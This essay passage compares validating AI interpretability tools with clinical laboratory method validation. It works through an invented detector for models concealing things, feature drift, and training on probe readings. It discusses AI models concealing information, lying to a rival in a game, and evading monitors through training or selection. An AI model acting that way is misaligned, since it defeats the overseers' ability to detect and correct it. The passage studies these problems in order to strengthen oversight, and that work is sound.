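If the readings follow a bell curve, only 5% of them are off by more than the total error in the direction of the bias. The first glucose meter from earlier had a bias of 0.3 mmol/L and a standard deviation of 0.07, which gives a total error of 0.42. The second had no bias and a standard deviation of 0.4, which gives 0.66. A clinic that allows a total error of 0.5 would accept only the first meter. This limit is for single readings, so it would be the wrong rule for someone who wants the average of a thousand people, because the second meter was better for that.

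A result close to the limit needs a further rule, because the measurement is uncertain. Suppose a regulation allows 10 micrograms of lead per litre of drinking water, and the laboratory's standard uncertainty is 0.6. A water company that wants to be 95% confident of complying should accept only readings up to 9.0 (10 − 1.645 × 0.6). An inspector who wants to be equally confident of a violation before issuing a fine should wait for a reading above 11.0. A reading between 9.0 and 11.0 gives neither of them the confidence they want.

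Which side the margin falls on therefore depends on who has to prove what. A developer that wants to rely on a feature is in the water company's position, so uncertainty should count against the feature. *Minimum requirements for the estimation of measurement uncertainty* advises laboratories to estimate uncertainty at the levels where doctors make decisions. For the feature, that means testing it on the weakest concealment the developer needs to catch, since obvious cases would overstate how well it works.

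### A full validation of the concealment feature

This example applies the whole procedure to the invented concealment feature, using invented numbers. The feature is used to flag English chats with version 3.1 of the model for a person to read. Only whether it crosses the threshold matters, so each reading is a yes or a no, and the limits apply to error rates instead of total error. The developer has raised the threshold since the earlier examples to reduce false alarms, and therefore restricts the use to passages of concealment at least 200 tokens long.

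The developer sets its limits before it runs the tests:

- **Detection.** Complaints from users bring about half of all concealment to light anyway, and the developer will tolerate 5% of cases going unnoticed. The feature may therefore miss 10%, provided that users are just as likely to complain about the cases it misses.
- **False alarms.** Reviewers can read 2,100 conversations in every million. About 100 of these would be real cases, which leaves room for 2,000 innocent ones, or 0.2%.
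- **Seed agreement.** A concealment feature from a second dictionary, trained with another seed, has to catch at least 80% of the cases that the first one catches. This matters because the developer will need a new dictionary for its next model. But nothing about reviewers or users leads to exactly 80%, and the developer should record it as a judgement.

The developer compares the tool with a probe, which is a simple linear classifier. Such classifiers have beaten dictionaries at detecting concepts people can name. The developer adjusts the probe's threshold so that both tools raise the same number of false alarms.

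The test set contains 100 planted cases of concealment and 10,000 innocent conversations. The people and models that wrote the planted cases had no part in choosing the feature, setting its threshold or training the probe.

| Requirement, with 95% confidence | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detects at least 90% of cases | 96 of 100 | 96 |
| Flags at most 0.2% of innocent conversations | At most 12 of 10,000 | 9 |
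| Second dictionary catches at least 80% of the same cases | 84 of 96 | 86 |

It may seem odd that a 90% requirement takes 96 detections. The developer wants to limit the chance of approving a feature that isn't good enough, so it asks how often a feature with a true rate of exactly 90% would do this well by luck:

P(at least k detections) = Σ C(100, i) × 0.9ⁱ × 0.1¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 100

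For 95 detections, the probability is 5.8%, so the tool just fails, because one-sided 95% confidence allows at most 5%. For 96, it is 2.4%, and the tool passes. Equivalently, 95 detections show only that the true rate is above 89.8%, while 96 show that it is above 91.1%.

The bigger problem is that a good tool would often fail a test with only 100 cases. A feature with a true detection rate of 95% would reach the required 96 detections only 44% of the time. With 300 cases, it would need 279 detections, or 93%, and would succeed about 95% of the time. The developer has to choose the larger number at the start, though, because adding cases after a near miss and stopping once the result is good enough would give an inadequate tool several chances to pass by luck.

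The probe caught 97 cases, 94 of which the feature also caught. The feature caught two that the probe missed. Flagging a conversation when either tool responds would therefore catch 99 of the 100, but it could raise as many as 18 false alarms in 10,000, which is over the limit.

Both the feature and the probe are fit for this use, and a difference of one case is too small to show which is better. A developer that already runs the dictionary for research could reasonably use the feature, but one that would have to train a dictionary just for this purpose should use the probe. The main argument against the probe is that it was trained on planted examples and might rely on their quirks. The developer could check for this with a few real cases once reviewers have found some.

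Approval also has to lapse if conditions change. Each week, the developer could plant 20 cases in the stream and investigate if the feature misses four or more. At a detection rate of 96%, this would cause a needless investigation less than once every two years on average. If the rate fell to 70%, the check would catch the drop in the first week about 89% of the time.

### The same feature in other uses

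Nothing about the feature changes when a researcher uses it to look for hypotheses, or when a safety team wants to cite it in a release decision. Only the limits change:

| | Suggesting hypotheses | Flagging chats | Supporting a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | At least 50% | At least 90% | At least 99% |
| False alarms | At most 5% | At most 0.2% | At most 1% |
| Seed agreement | None needed | At least 80% | At least 95%, in each of four further dictionaries |
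| Inputs tested | Any chats | English chats | Chats and long tasks with tools |
| Result | Pass | Pass | Fail |

For hypotheses, the limits are loose because the next experiment will probably expose a mistake. The feature passes easily.

The feature is not good enough for the release decision. It missed four cases in 100, and a feature that detected 99% of cases would miss four or more only about 2% of the time, so this is strong evidence that its detection rate is below 99%. The second dictionary caught only 90% of the same cases, and nobody has tested the feature on tasks that use tools. Testing it on those tasks might fix the last problem, but a larger study of chats would probably just measure the shortfall in detection more precisely.

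### Standards for interpretability

Several groups have proposed standards for interpretability, and they differ most on whether to include numbers.

The website Mechanistic Validity has gone furthest. Its page *The Five Validity Types* lists five questions to ask about a claimed circuit. Is the thing it describes a coherent concept (construct validity)? Can people trust the instrument (measurement)? Does the evidence show that these components do the computation (internal)? Does the result hold elsewhere (external)? Does the evidence justify the interpretation (interpretive)? The page deliberately gives no total score, because a circuit can do well on one question and fail another.

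The numbers are in the detailed specifications. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity* requires a score to beat a random control by more than 0.10. This would rule out an example on the site in which a respectable-looking score of 0.48 turns out to have a random baseline of 0.44. It also asks for a reliability of at least 0.7, where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences:

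reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

The page's stated reason for this limit is that an instrument below 0.7 contributes more noise than signal. By the page's own formula, that happens only below 0.5. A limit of 0.7 may still be sensible, but it needs another reason.

Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* adds that researchers should name a metric, a threshold and a dataset before they collect evidence, to make clear which result would count against their claim. The site's maintainers know of no published circuit paper that has done this. They also place no published paper in their top tier, "Validated", although Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* gives that verdict, within a limited scope, to two results about toy models. They place dictionary features as a class in the lowest tier, "Proposed".

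The main weakness of these limits is that they are the same for every use. The concealment feature would easily pass the site's sensitivity test, yet it is unfit to support a release. But a researcher looking for ideas might do well with an instrument with a reliability of 0.6.

Lee and colleagues ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They say people need falsifiable claims to debug a known fault, reproducible ones to detect a hidden fault, and predictive ones to anticipate a fault nobody has seen yet. None of the four families of methods they rate meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two, while probes pass on reproducibility. Lee and colleagues set no numerical limits, so two people could disagree about whether 90% agreement between seeds is reproducible enough.

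Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, are wary of fixing standards too early. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism, both of which a third study found partly right. They propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticism and negative results at any time, and gradually turn what they learn into guidelines. Early examples of these guidelines include running a method on null baselines and checking whether absorption makes a feature miss cases. They want the guidelines to state minimum requirements, but they warn against treating them as a checklist that proves a study correct. This gradual approach is sensible for a young field, but it doesn't help a developer who has to decide this month whether a feature is good enough to use.

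A more mathematical proposal comes from Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. They treat an explanation as a short program that should follow the network step by step, with one function that translates activations into the program's symbols and another that translates back. Each of their four main axioms has to hold on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs:

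1. After every step, the program run from the start has the same symbols as the network.
2. Each step of the program, given the network's own input to that step, produces the right symbols.
3. Replacing all the network's steps up to some point with the program's leaves the final output unchanged.
4. Replacing any single step leaves the final output unchanged.

Errors build up across steps, so checking each step separately isn't enough. If each of five steps is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chain is right only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). Palumbo and colleagues count how many test inputs break each axiom and calculate an exact binomial confidence interval. They don't fix ε, the allowed error rate, so a developer can choose it to suit the use. So far they have applied the axioms only to two small networks, one that does modular addition and one that decides whether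 a logical formula can be true.

Barez and colleagues combine many of these ideas in a protocol. Researchers first define the behaviour of interest and what would count as success. They then choose baselines, including probes where labels exist, and report how well a method does on faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people. Barez and colleagues give formulas for all five criteria but admit that any thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and will need calibration.

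### A validation study in all but name

The work closest to a laboratory validation is Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, which treats interpretability as a problem of designing measurements. A researcher changes several parts of a network at once and records how the output moves:

ỹ = Ax + w

Each row of A lists which parts the researcher changed and by how much. ỹ contains the measured responses, x contains the unknown effect of each part, and w contains everything the linear formula misses. For example, if an intervention changes only parts 2 and 5, the response is a₂x₂ + a₅x₅ plus an error. Solving several such equations together gives the separate effects.

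Erramilli's first rule is to state the intended use before choosing the measurements. The estimated effects must then predict the results of interventions not used in the fitting, at the strength people will use. In one small model, estimates from gradients, which describe very small changes, explained 82% of the variation in the responses to large changes. The estimates were mostly too high, and multiplying them all by one factor, which a chemist would call correcting a bias, raised the explained variation to 96%.

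A correction factor alone can't fix some errors. Erramilli tested GPT-2 Small on sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a book to someone, so the model should answer "Bob". One group of attention heads promotes Bob's name, and another suppresses names that the model has already started to copy. Removing the promoting heads lowered Bob's lead over Alice by 0.30, and removing the suppressing heads raised it by 2.27. If the two effects simply added, removing both groups would have raised the lead by 1.97. It rose by only 0.14, because without the promoting heads, the suppressing heads had little to suppress. When Erramilli added a term for this interaction, the average error on new interventions fell from 0.386 to 0.259.

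In Qwen-2.5-7B, a larger chat model, the simple formula explained 98% of the variation in a measure of refusal. Erramilli had decided in advance that a formula with interactions would have to reduce the error by 5% to be worth using. It instead increased the error by 0.3%, with an interval from 3.6% worse to 5.7% better. Erramilli therefore kept the simple formula, but did not claim that the two were equally good, because the interval included improvements above 5%. The result shows that the estimates predict refusal under these interventions, but not that they describe the mechanism behind it.

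| Proposal | Main requirement | Numerical limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Validity | Evidence on five types of validity | Yes, the same for every use |
| Lee and colleagues | Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims | None |
| Lan and colleagues | Continuous public review | None, on purpose |
| Palumbo and colleagues | An explanation that matches the network at every step | An error rate ε, which the user chooses |
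| Barez and colleagues | Results on five dimensions, with baselines | None fixed |
| Erramilli | Correct predictions of new interventions | Set for individual experiments |

### Whether findings should wait

People who want to wait for better tools have more than one reason, and validation deals with some of these better than others.

One reason to doubt interpretability tools is that they make errors. Validation addresses this by testing whether a tool is good enough for its job despite its errors, as the flagging feature is. *Methodological disaster zone* describes training sparse autoencoders as "more art than science", but a laboratory tests the finished method, so this matters mainly when somebody has to train a replacement.

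Apollo Research raises a more fundamental worry, that the model may not use the features a dictionary finds. Such features can still be useful for flagging, just as a fever can reveal an infection without causing it, but the problem matters a great deal to someone who wants to edit the model or explain its answer.

Fit-for-purpose validation requires the developer to state how closely the predicted effect of changing a feature has to match the real one, and to test this on new inputs. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* argues that a claim has no definite content until someone sets a numerical threshold for disproving it. Objections to a tool should meet the same standard, so a critic could be asked which result would change their mind.

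*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features*, a critic's 2024 forum post, proposes mixing five real dictionary features with five made-up ones that have similar properties. Someone then has to tell them apart without using the dataset, although they may look at individual prompts. Someone who knew that five were real and guessed would have a 1 in 252 chance of sorting all ten correctly, so a single success would be informative. Identifying four of the five real features would be much weaker evidence, since guessing does at least that well about 10% of the time.

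Untested inputs remain a problem. A transcoder can match a model on familiar inputs through a different mechanism, as in Olah's toy example, and a post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, warns that the two may then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Passing a validation study wouldn't rule this out, because the study can only use inputs that somebody thought to include.

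The objector's best reply builds on this. People wanted to look inside models because they can't test every situation. If they may trust an interpretability tool only where they have tested it, they learn little from it that they couldn't learn by testing the model's behaviour, and the hard cases remain as uncertain as before. The objector would rather spend the effort on tools that recover the real mechanism, since that would justify predictions about new situations.

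This reply is largely right about release decisions. A developer shouldn't treat an inactive feature as evidence about kinds of input on which it has never been tested. The reply is a much weaker reason to hold back hypotheses, which somebody will test anyway, or flags, which a person will read. A better tool would raise the same question, because someone would still have to show that it had recovered the real mechanism.

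In the meantime, a developer can measure part of the problem by keeping some kinds of input out of development and then testing the feature on them. If the feature detected 96% of concealment in chats but only 60% in held-out tasks with tools, the objector would have a strong case against using it for those tasks. If it still detected 94%, the case for waiting would be weaker, at least for inputs no more unusual than those tasks.

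## Where the comparison with clinical chemistry fails

A developer whose tool passes all its tests has validated it for only one version of one model. A laboratory's validation of a sodium test applies more widely, because a sodium ion is the same in every patient. Each model, by contrast, learns its own way of representing concepts, and further training can change that representation.

### Whether a tool still works on the next version

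In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on six base models, which have only learned to predict text, and applied the dictionaries to chat models built from those base models. Reconstruction was only 7–8% worse. Dictionaries don't always transfer this well. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports a failure on Gemma v1 2B, and *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports one at the deepest layer of a different kind of language model.

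Even where reconstruction held up, the dictionaries often represented the same text with different features. The base and chat models' activations clearly differed on roughly one in seven tokens, and on those tokens the two sets of active features had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.1 to 0.5. Galichin and colleagues also listed the 64 features in each version of Gemma 2 2B that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, and only five features were on both lists. A safety team that chose its features on the base model would mostly be monitoring the wrong ones in the chat model.

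Routine updates may change a model less. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) followed a small chat model through extra training on maths problems and found large changes in only about ten features, many of them for formatting. But a new version can also come from a new training run, and then there is no reason to expect the old dictionary's directions to mean anything in the new model. Somebody would first have to fit a translation between the two models' activations, as *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) did for models of different sizes.

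Simple classifiers seem to carry over better. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. On the main test set, the probes' AUROC, which measures how well they rank harmful requests above harmless ones, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. The thresholds were less reliable. Among requests in a second test set that only sounded harmful, the probes flagged 29–42% on the base models and 38–68% on successors trained to reason. A false-alarm rate validated on the base model would therefore have been wrong for the new model, even though the probes still ranked requests well.

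The connection between a reading and the model's behaviour can also change. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, including statements containing "not". Several base models still answered badly when asked about those statements, and post-training fixed their answers. The same internal reading could therefore accompany a wrong answer before post-training and a right one afterwards. In clinical chemistry terms, the probe would need a new clinical validation after post-training, although its analytical validation would still hold.

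### What laboratories do about a new reagent

Laboratories have a milder version of this problem whenever they open a new lot of reagent, the chemical that reacts with the sample. *User Evaluation of Acceptability of a Reagent Lot Change*, a CLSI guideline (Johansen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022), divides the work into two stages. The laboratory decides once how large a shift in results would matter to patients. It then checks each new lot by measuring a few patients' samples with both the old and the new lot.

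Suppose a glucose method has a standard deviation of 0.1 mmol/L, and a shift of 0.3 would matter. The laboratory measures three samples with each lot and rejects the new lot if the averages differ by more than 0.18. The chance of catching a shift of 0.3 is then

Φ((0.30 − 0.18) / (0.1 × √(2/3))) = Φ(1.47) ≈ 0.93

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. A lot that hadn't changed at all would fail about 3% of the time.

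The samples need to come from patients. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift*, describe what happened when their hospital laboratory in Nanjing switched to a new lot for creatinine, a waste product that shows how well the kidneys work. These are some of the readings, in micromoles per litre:

| Sample | Old lot | New lot |
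|---|---|---|
| Quality control material 1 | 135 | 134.6 |
| Quality control material 2 | 449.5 | 445 |
| Patient with the lowest level | 43.5 | 94.8 |
| Patient with the highest level | 887.9 | 892.1 |

Across 20 patients, the new lot's readings differed from the old lot's by 34% on average, while the quality control materials showed nothing wrong.

Reconstruction error could mislead a developer in the same way. *Feature Drift* found good reconstruction alongside large changes in which features were active. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested a public dictionary on copies of Gemma 3 1B that the researchers had shrunk by removing weights. With half the weights gone, the unexplained variation rose only from 1.1% to 2.4% under the better of two removal methods. The paper concludes that people who use this method can keep their dictionaries. That may be true for some uses, but a team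 that relies on one feature would still have to test that feature.

A developer could copy the laboratory's check by feeding the same conversations to both versions and comparing the feature's activations before applying the threshold. An activation gives more information than a yes or no, so this should take fewer conversations than a full validation. But three would be too few, because a feature may change on only some kinds of conversation, much as the new creatinine lot doubled the lowest reading and barely changed the highest.

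Developers also face a difficulty that laboratories don't, because the concealment in the saved conversations was the old model's, and to the new model those conversations are text that somebody else wrote. The developer would have to get the new model to conceal something itself. In a laboratory only the reagent has changed, whereas here the model, which corresponds to the patient, has changed too, so the situation is closer to moving a test from male rats to women.

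For some tests, laboratories expect a shift. Johansen and colleagues exclude clotting times from their procedure because the reagents are biological materials that vary between lots. Doctors get around this by using a ratio with a correction for each reagent, the international normalised ratio (INR):

INR = (patient's clotting time / normal clotting time)^ISI

The ISI is the reagent's sensitivity index. If the normal clotting time is 12 seconds and a patient's sample takes 24 seconds with a reagent whose index is 1.0, the INR is 2.0. The sample might take 20 seconds with another reagent, but if that reagent's index is 1.36, the INR is again 2.0. A developer could similarly give each model version its own threshold, set at the activation that only 0.1% of innocent conversations exceed. This would restore the false-alarm rate, but it wouldn't help if the feature had stopped responding to concealment.

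### What revalidation would cost

The computing is probably manageable. Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much computing power for its first Gemma Scope collection as it had used to train Gemma 2 9B, but that produced a very large set of dictionaries, and a developer that relies on one feature needs only one dictionary. For the next collection, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) adapted the base models' dictionaries to the chat models instead of starting again.

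People's time may cost more. If a planted case takes 20 minutes to produce and check, 300 cases take 100 hours. The developer can reuse its scripts and innocent conversations, so the second validation should be cheaper. But the developer still has to check each time whether the new model concealed something.

Retraining the tool for each version can also create differences that aren't in the model. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave one model 14 system prompts without changing its weights, and tested probes for the truth on conversations in which it was supposed to lie. When the probe was retrained for every prompt, its AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the AUROC of a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. A developer with a new model should therefore run both the old probe and the retrained one on it, as a laboratory measures the same samples with both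 lots.

### When the reading becomes a training target

A developer can change a model by training it on an interpretability tool's readings, whereas a laboratory doesn't change a patient's blood by testing it. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) treats such training as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure may become unreliable once people make it a target. After the training, a low reading might mean that the model has improved, or that it does the same thing in a way the tool can't detect.

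How the developer uses the reading seems to matter. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used a probe to train models away from harmful answers. When the training worked directly through the probe, the probe tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones in one model (AUROC 0.30), although newly fitted probes still separated them (0.83–0.87). When the probe's score served only as a reward, its AUROC stayed at 0.84–0.86, compared with 0.87 in a model trained without a penalty for harm.

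The interpretability company Goodfire also reports, in its post *Features as Rewards*, that probes kept working as monitors after it had used them as rewards to reduce made-up facts. These results are encouraging, but they cover a few models and limited training. The accompanying paper of the same name (2026) identifies limited data as the central difficulty, because many reward functions fit the same few examples and a model may learn to exploit the wrong one.

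Safety researchers disagree about whether to train models on readings of their internals. The forum post *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* defends research on this as a fairly normal area. A commenter on the post objected that developers need interpretability tools as a held-out test of whether a model is safe.

Medicine isn't completely free of this problem. Some people's blood pressure rises because a doctor is measuring it, and some athletes time their doping to avoid a positive test. Anti-doping authorities keep old samples and test them again years later with newer methods. A developer could likewise keep one interpretability tool out of training and use it to check the others.

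A developer would also have to keep the tool out of model selection. Suppose a developer has ten candidate versions that all conceal things, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the check by luck. The chance that at least one passes is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the developer releases whichever version passes, it has selected for a misleading reading without training on the tool's output. The context-of-use statement should therefore record whether anyone has used the tool to train or choose the model.

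When a probe starts to fail, the model hasn't necessarily learned to hide anything. In Jayabahu's game, a model learned to tell an ally a secret number, 0 or 1, and to give a rival the wrong one. A probe for the true number, trained on conversations with allies, had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. The probe may have learned to read the expected answer instead of the true number, since the two are always the same with allies. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation found the true number every time.

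### Limits without outcome data

Doctors have treated diabetes for decades and know roughly what happens to patients when a glucose reading is wrong. CAST, a controlled comparison in which 89 patients died, showed that two heart drugs were dangerous. Nobody has similar records for serious concealment by an AI model, so a developer that accepts a 10% miss rate has little evidence of what those misses will lead to.

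Laboratories often base their limits on natural variation or the state of the art instead, but they can accept that because doctors already have long experience with the tests.

For failures that occur occasionally, developers could collect the data. If a model conceals something in one conversation in 10,000, about three million conversations would contain 300 real cases, but reading them all at two minutes each would take 100,000 hours. If developers read only the conversations that their feature flags, they will find only the cases it catches, and the feature will appear to miss nothing. Medical researchers call this verification bias, and they avoid it by also following up some of the people who tested negative. With failures this rare, developers would have to read very many unflagged conversations to find even a few misses.

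Researchers cannot collect examples of a failure that has never happened. Similarly, deliberately exposing people to nerve agents or anthrax would be unethical, so the FDA can approve treatments for them based on animal studies. Models with planted behaviours could serve the same role as the animals, but they may not behave like the real thing, which is the commutability problem again. Researchers also know less about how these models differ from real cases than biologists know about how rats differ from people.

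### Explanations that aren't numbers

An attribution graph is a description, such as "the words Digital, Analytics and Group led to the answer DAG", and a description has no standard deviation. Much of medicine also relies on descriptions, such as a radiologist's account of a scan or a pathologist's account of a tissue sample. Researchers validate these by giving the same images to several readers who can't see one another's answers.

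The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two teams read the attribution graphs for 100 prompts and decide whether the model recalled each answer or worked it out. They agree on 85. If each team chooses "recalled" half the time, they would agree on 50 by chance, and κ is 0.70. If each chooses "recalled" 90% of the time, chance agreement rises to 82 and κ falls to 0.17. The same 85% agreement can therefore be fairly good or little better than chance, depending on how often the teams choose "recalled".

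Medicine also turns images into numbers when a use needs only a number, as with kidney volume. A developer could do the same by using each graph to answer one question, such as whether features related to refusal influenced the model's answer, and counting how often the result is correct.

The comparison works less well for the explanation as a whole. A surgeon can remove a suspected tumour, and a pathologist can then say whether the radiologist was right. The closest equivalent for a circuit is to intervene on the model, but two different algorithms can both pass the same intervention tests perfectly. Researchers can validate the claim that teams read a graph consistently, or that it predicts the effect of removing a feature, but they have no equivalent of the tissue sample to check whether it shows the model's real mechanism.

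### Who checks the laboratories

A hospital laboratory doesn't have to judge its own accuracy alone. In proficiency testing, an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and scores each result:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / allowed standard deviation

If the assigned glucose value is 5.0 and the allowed standard deviation is 0.2, a laboratory that reports 5.5 has a z-score of 2.5. Organisers usually treat a score beyond 2 as a warning and a score beyond 3 as a failure. Reference laboratories can supply the assigned values, and accreditation bodies inspect how each laboratory works.

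Interpretability has no established system like this. National metrology institutes, which maintain each country's measurement standards, may be best placed to help build one. *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from the UK's institute, NPL, argues that these bodies are independent of AI companies, know how to trace a result back to a standard, and have long experience with uncertainty. It also acknowledges that their thoroughness makes them slow and that they have far less money and fewer staff than large technology companies. NPL thinks that continuing checks on whether AI systems meet requirements should probably fall to other organisations.

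NPL helped found the AI Standards Hub with the British Standards Institution and the Alan Turing Institute. Its European projects on machine learning cover heart recordings, mammograms, wearable sensors and pollen, all closer to ordinary measurement than the inside of a language model. The metrologists' new vocabulary for yes-or-no properties would suit a flagging feature, but it doesn't provide a method for testing one.

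An organiser could start a small proficiency scheme with open models. *Gemma Scope 2* provides dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, so several teams could use the same procedure to estimate the effect of the same component, and the organiser could calculate the right answer. Scoring the dictionaries themselves would be harder. McDougall and colleagues note that researchers don't agree on a reliable measure of their quality.

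Some good practices need no institution. A laboratory that uses several instruments for the same test must compare them at least twice a year, according to APHL's *Related Processes (Laboratory Test Verification and Validation Toolkit)*, guidance from an association of US public health laboratories. A developer with two concealment detectors could start making the same regular comparison now.

### Validation as a checklist

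Chemists also have doubts about validation. In *Principles of method validation*, a talk on methods that separate and weigh molecules, Rebane (2025) accepts that a checklist makes validation traceable and keeps people from forgetting something important, but warns that it can give false assurance, especially to people with less experience. For example, a laboratory might tick the box for selectivity after testing 20 blanks, none of which contained the substance that interferes with the test.

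Rebane would rather start from what could go wrong, such as measuring the wrong compound, and then choose the tests. For the concealment feature, that might mean asking which innocent conversations look most like concealment before deciding how many blanks to run.

The Nanjing laboratory's experience supports both the critics and the defenders of checklists. Its quality control was satisfactory, and two months earlier the old lot had scored 100% in a national proficiency test. Neither result revealed the problem with the new lot. But a technician had also overlooked the laboratory's rule that staff should compare five samples before changing lots. Staff caught the error before sending out the results because several readings didn't fit the patients' symptoms or earlier tests. The day's median had also jumped to 102, after never exceeding 70 in the previous month.

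A developer could likewise monitor the share of conversations flagged by its feature. That would reveal a sudden large increase in false alarms, but it might not reveal missed cases. At the error rates in the earlier validation, the feature would flag about 996 conversations per million, of which 96 are real cases. If an update made the feature miss every real case, the total would fall by only about 10%. An ordinary change in what users talk about could hide that drop, so the developer would still need the planted cases.

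### Higher costs and real limits

New model versions mainly make the standard more expensive to meet, provided the developer can finish testing each one before it replaces the previous version. A process as slow as the FDA's qualification programme couldn't keep up. People can build the missing institutions, though this also costs money. The remedy for empty checklists is to think more about each use.

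Training on a tool's readings is a real limit because it can invalidate the earlier evidence, and the developer then needs evidence from a source the training hasn't affected. Missing outcome data is a limit for failures that nobody has seen. A developer can measure how many planted cases its feature misses, but it can't derive an acceptable number from harms that have never occurred, so setting that number remains a judgement. Structured explanations are partly a limit. A developer can check one answer from a graph by using more readers and experiments, but no number of them would establish the whole mechanism while rival explanations pass the same tests.
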